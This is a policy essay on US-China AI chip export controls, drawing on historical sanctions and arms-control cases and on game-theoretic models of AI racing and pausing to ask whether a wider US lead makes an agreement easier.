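Libya is the clearest case of a government giving up dangerous weapons programmes under economic pressure. The United States imposed sanctions in 1986, and the United Nations (UN) restricted air travel, arms sales and some oil equipment from 1992, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. At first the demands were mostly about terrorism. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed.

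American sanctions remained, and relief depended on Libya ending its weapons programmes. Libyan officials began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October, authorities seized a ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme impossible to deny. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, an American aircraft flew out the most sensitive documents and equipment. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

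Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began just as the secret talks with Libya did, for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more weight to years of diplomacy that combined pressure with limited demands and a credible promise of relief, noting that Libya had been seeking a settlement since well before the invasion. Fear of an attack may have affected the timing, but it can't explain why Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, expected to be better off after complying. For that, he needed a promise that Washington wasn't trying to overthrow him.

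In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war on the side of Gaddafi's opponents, who captured and killed him. NATO acted because he was threatening his own people, and the 2003 deal had not promised to protect him if he did that. Even so, North Korea's foreign ministry argued at the time that disarmament had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack. An assurance about one dispute may therefore do little to reassure a government that expects others.

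### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal was much more detailed than Libya's and gave both sides more to lose. The UN first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. From 2012, American and European restrictions on oil sales and banking roughly halved Iran's oil exports. At first the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. The negotiations succeeded only after the United States accepted that some enrichment would continue.

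Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67% and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, both for 15 years. For ten years it would have about 6,100 installed centrifuges, down from about 19,000. International inspectors would monitor the whole programme. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. In January 2016, after the inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

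President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Less than two weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed 12 demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment. This must have looked to an Iranian official like the pattern Cebul and colleagues described, in which compliance brings further demands.

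Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them one at a time. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is technically close to bomb grade. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring the UN sanctions, which returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

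The restoration worked through a clause called snapback. If a participant in the deal complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran. This gave Western governments a strong defence against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no equivalent against an American withdrawal. It could only exceed the limits on its own programme, which eventually cost it European support as well.

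Under the nuclear deal, Iran accepted deep cuts to its program and close inspection for more than three years, which sanctions alone had never achieved. Critics regard the deal's expiry dates and the know-how Iran kept as fatal faults, but it failed because the United States stopped providing sanctions relief and Iran then stopped observing the limits on its program. A Chinese negotiator considering a multi-year exchange with Washington would find that history hard to ignore.

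### Supercomputers and the nuclear test ban

In the 1990s the United States came close to trading computing power for an arms control commitment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. A country that has stopped testing needs another way to check whether its ageing warheads still work. The United States combined data from past tests with laboratory experiments and computer simulations. Supercomputers therefore made a test ban easier to accept, but they could also help design new warheads.

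US Secretary of Defense William Perry first raised the possibility of sharing computer simulation technology with China when he visited Beijing in October 1994, partly to discourage further Chinese nuclear tests. He discussed simulation as a replacement for testing. The Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994) quotes him as favouring an exchange of information "to the extent we can do that without compromising security". A senior Chinese official was interested but expected non-nuclear countries to object that such an exchange would be another form of proliferation.

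*Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), a Japan Times opinion piece, cites a New York Times report that Perry had offered the technology in exchange for China's signature. Perry's public remarks contained no such condition. China also seems to have decided to sign before Perry arrived. When Hecker visited Beijing in March 1994, a leader of China's weapons laboratory was already certain that China would sign after a few more tests. China held the tests and then signed in 1996.

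The Russian case is much better documented. In August 1995 President Clinton wrote to President Yeltsin to propose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Russia had wanted to allow experiments with yields of up to ten tons of explosive. Clinton added that the United States was interested in more scientific cooperation, including contacts between the two countries' laboratories.

The Clinton Presidential Library's declassified papers, *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026), include the letter and a set of drafts from 13 October 1995. One draft contains ground rules for the cooperation, which would start only after the treaty was signed, involve no classified information and include nothing with a direct application to weapons design. A second draft's list of possible subjects includes lasers, accident response, the ageing of materials and ways to detect secret tests, but not supercomputers.

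According to a covering memo, an American official would give the list to her Russian counterpart in London two days later. The ground rules were for the Americans' own guidance. If the plan went ahead, the Russians received an attractive list of topics that left out some of the White House's intended restrictions, though it made clear that the work would be unclassified.

In the mid-1990s, Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories tried to buy American computers. Export rules then measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, a forerunner of today's TPP score. Under a policy of October 1995, sales to Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for civilian ones, and sales for nuclear weapons work always needed one. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the American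 company Convex applied in November 1995 to sell the laboratories three machines, the fastest of them rated at 4,564 MTOPS and priced at $3.8 million. IBM later applied to sell one. The stated uses were environmental modelling and nuclear safety.

In the summer of 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asked for a Convex computer. *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a statement by Congress's auditors at GAO, put its top speed at about 34,500 million theoretical operations per second. The Russian laboratories probably had nothing above 3,500 million. On 9 September Mikhailov confirmed in a letter that the computer would help check the reliability of Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia signed the nuclear test ban on 24 September. In October the White House told the Commerce Department not to approve the pending sales.

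In December a Russian official complained that the United States had broken a promise to provide two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) records that State Department spokesman James Rubin denied this in October 1997. He said American negotiators had never said anything that anyone could fairly interpret as a commitment to provide such computers. They had offered extensive scientific exchanges, he said, but only at the unclassified level.

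The 1995 drafts support Rubin's account. GAO also quoted an American laboratory official who said that the cooperation under discussion did not require exporting supercomputers. None of this rules out an unrecorded promise, or a casual remark that a Russian scientist took for one. But the only known evidence for a promise is what Russian officials said after Washington had refused the sales. The United States did offer cooperation after Russia signed, and the two governments either misunderstood each other about what it included or later disagreed because it suited them.

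In January 1997 Mikhailov announced at a press conference that his ministry had obtained five American computers anyway. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that Silicon Graphics had sent four machines worth $650,000 to the laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence, on the understanding that they would be used to model water pollution. An IBM system worth $7 million had reached the other main laboratory, Arzamas-16, reportedly through a European middleman. Russian officials later presented the purchases as a response to the American refusal, although the Silicon Graphics machines had shipped in September 1996, the month before the White House decision.

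Harold Johnson of the GAO told Congress in April 1997 that Chelyabinsk-70 could assemble a computer of about 14,000 MTOPS from everything Russia said it had acquired. That was roughly four times as powerful as any computer a Russian weapons laboratory was likely to have had before. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that Mikhailov said Russia would obey the test ban but would use simulations to design new warheads. Americans who opposed the sales had correctly predicted how Russia would use the machines.

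The punishments were small. IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. received a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000 for illegally exporting a system that had sold for $7 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay a little under $1.2 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The diplomatic damage lasted longer. Lelyveld (1999) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Russia refused for more than two years to return the IBM computers or let Americans inspect them. Congress tightened the export rules in 1997.

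The two governments settled the dispute in September 1999. Russia moved the IBM machines out of the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre that the United States was helping to fund in the same closed city. Lelyveld interviewed two American experts who disagreed about whether this mattered. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project said that nobody had devised an effective safeguard for a supercomputer, so Russia could use the machines for weapons if it wanted to. Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association thought that computers had improved so much in three years that these no longer mattered.

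Export limits at the time support Diamond's view. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* puts the IBM system at about 10,000 MTOPS. That July, Clinton had announced that civilian buyers in Russia would soon be able to buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. The US government had spent almost three years trying to recover a machine that was below the new limit.

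### What the cases have in common, and how chips differ

When the United States offered relief, American politics repeatedly changed the terms or ended the deal. Congress made the offer to the Soviet Union less attractive in 1974, Clinton dropped the human rights condition on China's tariffs under pressure from business, and a new president abandoned the Iran deal. In these cases the other side had at least as much reason to distrust Washington as officials in Washington had for their usual worry that the other side would cheat.

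The two agreements that produced disarmament also had similar designs. Libya and Iran took steps that inspectors could confirm, and most of the sanctions relief followed those steps. In the supercomputer affair, by contrast, nobody wrote down exactly what Russia would get for signing, and nobody could check what a computer was doing once it arrived. Because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, they can suggest what makes a deal work, but they can't be used to estimate how often deals succeed.

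None of these earlier cases closely resembles a trade of AI chips, but they can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the differences between the two can themselves be instructive. If a policy worked because of some feature that AI lacks, there is good reason to expect it to fail for AI.

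| Case | Main difference from AI chips |
|---|---|
| CoCom | The Soviet Union already had the weapons that the treaties limited. China is still trying to get the capability that an AI agreement would limit. |
| Japan | Oil is gone once a navy burns it. Chips keep working for years after an embargo starts. |
| Jackson–Vanik | Anyone could count the emigrants, and lower tariffs did little for the Soviet army. |
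| Libya | The nuclear programme relied on smuggled parts and was far from a bomb. China has a huge AI industry of its own. |
| Iran | The United States could cut off trade and banking again. It can't take back chips it has delivered. |
| Supercomputers | A few machines could make a real difference to a weapons laboratory. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips. |

The last two differences partly offset each other. A Chinese leader who remembered the Iran deal might insist on receiving chips early, because a later president couldn't undo a shipment. But a useful quantity of AI chips is large enough that Washington could still deliver it in instalments over several years.

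## Whether a wider lead makes an agreement easier

Some supporters of chip controls expect the controls to bring about an agreement, because they think China will accept limits on AI only once it has fallen too far behind to hope to catch up.

### The case for pressure first

The fullest statement of this view is Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, the former Biden administration official who wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, thinks China worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He argues that as long as China believes it can catch up, and doesn't expect to be punished for cheating, it has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it from closing the gap. He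 cites China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States, and the 2024 meeting on AI risk, where by his account Chinese diplomats mostly complained about chip controls.

He then argues that the US government can change what the Chinese government expects. He put the American lead at eight months and thought much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so its developers depend on American chips that they buy, rent or smuggle, and on chips that Chinese factories make with American technology. The US government could cut off all of these supplies.

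McGuire thinks that if the Chinese government saw a wide and growing American lead and regarded American AI as a grave threat, it would want even a treaty that restrained the United States only modestly. It would have little leverage over the terms, but it would be more likely to keep its promises because it would expect the United States to detect any cheating with its superior models and punish it. This resembles Pape's account of coercion by denial, in which a target gives up what it no longer expects to get.

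*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a similar case. It argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that work with China on safety has the best prospects when the American advantage is large. It also argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the argument about haste doesn't depend on that.

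During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he doubted that the planned AI talks would be happening in the same form if China had such a lead over the United States, according to the news site Domino Theory. Nobody can check what China would have done if it were ahead. McGuire himself says that Beijing had long wanted such talks as a way to get American technology. If he is right, being behind makes China more eager to talk but no more willing to accept limits.

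### How large the lead is

Published estimates range from almost nothing to about ten months, largely because they measure different things.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. By this measure, DeepSeek's model was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models that were only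 two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were not public. McGuire also gives a figure of eight months but doesn't name a source.

Public tests tend to understate how far the follower is behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, put models that anyone can download about four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

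The most recent estimate is much lower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Raschka looked up its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

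Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best downloadable American model was 177 days behind. The American lead over China is shorter than Raschka's figure if a Chinese company has a stronger model that it keeps to itself, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. The lead is longer if American companies have even better unreleased models. Epoch AI also compares open and closed models, and its average gap since January 2026 is four months.

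Stanford University's AI Index gave a different impression in the spring, calling the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. That figure is a difference in scores, and even a small difference can take months to make up, particularly near the top of a test.

An overall figure can also hide a large gap in one skill. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in British and American tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the hacking scores.

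Both governments can read these measurements in the way that suits them. McGuire's argument works only if Beijing concludes that it can't catch up, but a Chinese official who wanted to reject that conclusion could cite Stanford.

### Whether controls could widen it

So far the lead has not obviously widened under the controls. On Raschka's scale, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared in January 2025, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls. McGuire would add that nobody has yet tried the policy he recommends. The rule on remote access, which partly closes one of the loopholes he criticized, took effect only on 19 November 2026.

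McGuire gives no calculation for his figure of 18 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that large models' demand for compute doubles every six to ten months. If progress depended on compute alone, halving China's supply would set China back by one doubling time. Adding 10 to 16 months to the lead would then require cutting Chinese developers' compute to between a half and a sixth of what they would otherwise have. That seems possible if they depend on foreign chips as heavily as McGuire believes.

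Progress depends on more than compute. Anthropic says that Chinese companies also stay close through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, often obtained through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chip controls don't block those accounts. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute would still hamper distillation, which itself takes a good deal of computing, but it also wants separate measures against distillation.

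Even successful controls would take time to widen the lead. Suppose they cut Chinese progress to half the American pace. A China eight months behind would immediately need 16 months, rather than eight, to reach today's American level. But Epoch AI, CAISI and Raschka measure the lead by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and that figure would grow by only half a month each month. It would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, or 30 months if the true starting point is three. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028, so the wide lead might come too late to bring about an agreement before the most dangerous period.

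### What a follower far behind would want

China's record on arms control, which McGuire cites to show that Beijing won't negotiate while it hopes to catch up, also counts against his conclusion. China has been far behind the United States in nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, yet it has not sought limits on both sides. It has said that the countries with much larger arsenals should cut theirs first. McGuire notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. A country that thinks this way will be more suspicious of a treaty the further behind it is, because the treaty would preserve a larger gap.

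The Soviet Union behaved similarly when its disadvantage was greatest. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. Moscow rejected inspection on those terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the American arsenal was still several times larger, and to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly comparable. The size of the American lead therefore does not explain very well when the two countries reached agreements.

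McGuire gives more weight to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it, after years of fruitless negotiation. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience, and McGuire doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to give them one. But if fear of catastrophe produced the 1963 agreements, it isn't clear that a wider lead would create the same fear. It would make Chinese leaders more afraid of the United States, but not necessarily of AI.

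Fearon's example of two people dividing $100 suggests that a stronger position changes the terms of a deal more than the chance of reaching one. When each is equally likely to win a fight, both prefer any split that gives the first person between $30 and $70 to fighting. Raising the first person's chance of winning to 70% moves that range to between $50 and $90, but it is still $40 wide. A longer American lead would similarly let Washington ask for more, and if Washington did, agreement would be no easier than before.

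The United States and China have already reached one agreement without an 18-month American lead. McGuire predicted that nuclear launch decisions would probably be the only military use of AI that the two governments would agree to restrict. In November 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions more generally. The best Chinese open model was then two to three months behind by Raschka's measure. This doesn't refute McGuire's main claim, which is about limits on development, because the November agreement sets none. But there is little sign that Washington has to widen its lead before it can get agreements on incident reports and rules on military use.

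McGuire's expectation that China would comply out of fear has better support. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a follower with less compute needs longer to catch up in secret, which makes cheating easier to deter. But McGuire doesn't explain how better AI models would find a hidden training run, and those models would also help the United States hide one of its own. China would be signing a treaty with a stronger partner that it couldn't monitor closely or punish. By Powell's reasoning, a large lead also creates a commitment problem for the follower, which can't be sure the leader will keep the agreement.

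### Why the leader would limit itself

McGuire expects China to want constraints on American AI, but he says less about why the United States would agree to them if it were two years ahead.

American officials have talked more about setting rules for others. Around the time of the May summit, Lawder of Reuters quoted Bessent as saying the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules for AI "and then roll those out to the world". Bessent also said he didn't want to stifle innovation. McGuire told Politico, according to Domino Theory, that a larger lead would let the United States develop the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. A country that sets the rules this way can leave out any that would slow it down.

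A leader's best reason to accept limits is fear of its own technology. A wide lead makes it easier to be cautious and still stay ahead. If the leader stops for three months to test a model while the follower keeps going at the leader's old pace, a three-month lead disappears, but a 24-month lead only shrinks to 21 months.

A wider lead reduces the leading country's need for a treaty, because it can pause development for a while without one. It needs China to pause too only if it wants to pause for longer than its lead would last. For a shorter pause, the extra time would be more useful than an agreement with China.

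A national lead may not produce that caution, because American companies also compete with each other. If three American laboratories are within weeks of one another, none of them has two years to spare, however far behind China is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the share of computing power they could all spend on making models more capable, with the share chosen to serve their joint interest. One laboratory following the rule alone would lengthen the period much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

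The numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They shouldn't be treated as forecasts, but the problem they illustrate is real. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The US government would have to impose a limit on American development before it could offer one to China. A long lead would at least weaken the objection that such a limit would let China win the race.

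### Earlier models of racing and safety

Game theorists have studied for more than a decade how a lead affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

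How much the teams dislike one another matters too. The model's enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team would be just as happy for a rival to win safely, to 1, when it would find that as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level works out at:

safety = Δ / e

Here Δ is the size of the leader's lead in capability, and safety can't exceed 1. At full enmity the follower abandons all precautions, and the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 means 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead does. Chip controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would therefore leave the danger unchanged.

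This supports Anthropic's view that a close race is bad for safety, but it isn't direct evidence about treaties, because the teams can't make any. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger. They found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows it can win by taking a little less care.

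*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies this kind of theory to rival states developing a technology whose accidents could harm them both. An agreement needs both states to sign, so the follower's temptation to take risks matters as much as the leader's caution.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled both sides' choices about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant thinking. Each of two states either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of being first is:

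P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Δ is again the leader's advantage, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. P rises from 0.50 when Δ/σ is 0 to 0.73 when it is 1 and 0.88 when it is 2. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 of capability.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C. A state can also win while pausing, without this risk, so the "pause" is closer to careful development than to a complete halt.

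Each state compares what it expects to get from racing and from pausing. Let q be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when:

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Roussel and colleagues set W to 1 and σ to 0.1 for well-informed enemies. With those settings, these formulas give the following minimum values of C.

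| Δ/σ | Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Follower pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | Any cost | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

As the gap grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would gain little by racing and would take a needless risk. For the follower, racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It loses control only if it wins and is then unlucky, a chance of about 6%. At parity, racing would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but carry a 12% chance of losing control, so a follower that is far behind gains nearly as much for half the risk.

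A pause by both sides holds only if C is high enough for both, so it depends on the follower, which is the more reluctant side. The next table shows which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state would do better by changing only its own choice.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Δ/σ = 0 | Δ/σ = 1 | Δ/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause, or both race | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
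| 4 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, widening the lead does harm. Two equal states could trust each other to pause. At a moderate gap, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. At a wide gap, the leader pauses alone. Roussel and colleagues describe an unavoidable race as typical of near-parity, but with these values, under their formulas, the pressure to race is strongest at a moderate lead, when Δ/σ is about 1.3.

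Setting the harm from losing control of AI at 4 gives the result McGuire hopes for. At parity or a moderate gap, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it pauses whatever the follower does, and a follower that fears losing control this much then prefers to pause too. A wide lead can therefore make trust unnecessary, but only if the follower is already very worried about AI itself.

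The model leaves out McGuire's other mechanism, punishment for cheating, which could make up for a lower level of worry. With C at 2 and Δ/σ at 2, the follower expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. An expected penalty of 0.09, or 9% of the value of victory, would remove the temptation to race. If the leader had a one-in-three chance of catching the follower in time, the actual penalty would have to be a little over a quarter of the value of victory. A much stronger power could plausibly threaten that, though this assumes that the leader catches the follower before the follower wins.

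This analysis shows that a wider lead has opposite effects on the leader and the follower, and that the effect on the follower can be larger. It isn't enough to determine whether a lead of 8, 18 or 24 months would make an agreement easier, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into Δ/σ.

### How much depends on the assumptions

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the follower's threshold at the wide gap drops from 3.56 to 2.19. Anthropic doubts that the competition has a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If so, W may be well below 1, and sharing the benefits of AI with China might help an agreement as much as lengthening the lead would.

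Uncertainty about who will win also makes an agreement easier. If σ doubles to 0.2 while the advantage in capability stays the same, the follower's threshold falls from 3.56 to 1.57, because luck matters more and racing brings less benefit. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always builds it.

They also give both states the same C. They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up. But when the gap is wide, the follower's fear matters most, and the views of American voters are weak evidence about fear in Beijing.

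Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race in any case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to keep going. Suppose whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms each side by D, and otherwise wins a prize of 1. Going first is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × D, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.2 × D. The difference is 0.8 however large D is, so both sides hurry. If D is 10, for example, going first is worth −1.2, but letting the rival go first is worth −2. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race, which is a reason to doubt that an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis would help.

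Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what a state can achieve by holding back. In their model, a careful state may still win and thereby prevent a catastrophe, whereas in Tan's, the second state to deploy gets almost nothing and suffers the same catastrophe anyway. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. If Tan is right about races already under way, widening the lead before negotiating could use up the period in which fear of AI still makes restraint possible.

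These models of states all include only two. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense, and Gan finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not solve that problem if a third country could buy enough chips to compete.

Theorists disagree about whether rivals should know how their capabilities compare. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge made races more dangerous. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. Both can be true, since knowing that a rival is close tempts a state to neglect safety, while not knowing whether the rival has kept its word makes a state reluctant to keep its own. Ideally, an inspection system for AI would confirm that each side was observing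 the limit without revealing exactly how far apart they were.

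## Whether denial makes the race harder to stop

Even if a wider American lead would make China more willing to accept limits, the controls that build the lead may provoke responses that outlast any negotiation. Critics of the controls fear lock-in, in which the restrictions and the responses to them become too hard to reverse, politically or materially. Chinese companies may replace American chips, and Chinese officials may come to distrust American proposals. In the United States, the controls may gain defenders, and Congress may write them into law.

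### Substitution

A Chinese company that can't count on American chips has to buy Chinese ones, even if they are worse. Its orders pay for the chipmaker's next design, and its engineers find faults in the chips and write the missing software. Developers who are short of chips also learn to train models with less computing power. By the time Washington offers to relax the controls, the company has less need for American chips.

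In the worked example of a trade, the chips were worth 5 to the follower, and making the commitment meant a loss of 3. If substitution reduced the value of the chips by 15% a year, they would be worth about 3.1 after three years and 2.6 after four. At 2.6, the chips would no longer make up for the loss, so the follower would turn down a deal it would have welcomed at the start.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have become more efficient. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the controls pushed researchers at DeepSeek to get more out of a limited number of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and to synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American company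 can apply them to many more chips. Extra chips are therefore still worth having, even though efficiency makes a shortage easier to manage.

Huawei's output is harder to judge. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C does roughly four fifths as many operations a second as an H200, so meeting that target would match the raw speed of about 470,000 H200s. That would be a large increase, but McGuire estimates that China's output in 2026 would still be only about 2% of American firms'.

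Some of Huawei's earlier chips relied on foreign-made dies, so they weren't really substitutes for foreign chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the processor dies for an earlier Ascend chip. Huawei had obtained them through intermediaries despite the controls.

China's share of the world's computing power is larger than its share of chip production, because its companies have bought, smuggled and stockpiled foreign chips. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that China had about 15% of the computing power in their dataset of large AI clusters, compared with 75% for the United States. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reason to conceal their clusters, so China's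 true share could be quite different.

Weak demand for H200s is the best evidence that substitution has reduced the value of relief. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Nvidia said the licences it received in May had drawn little interest, and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), MacCarthy argues that Chinese authorities don't want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. In MacCarthy's view, they would rather accept a temporary gap in training ability than depend on the United States permanently, so the controls only help them become self-sufficient.

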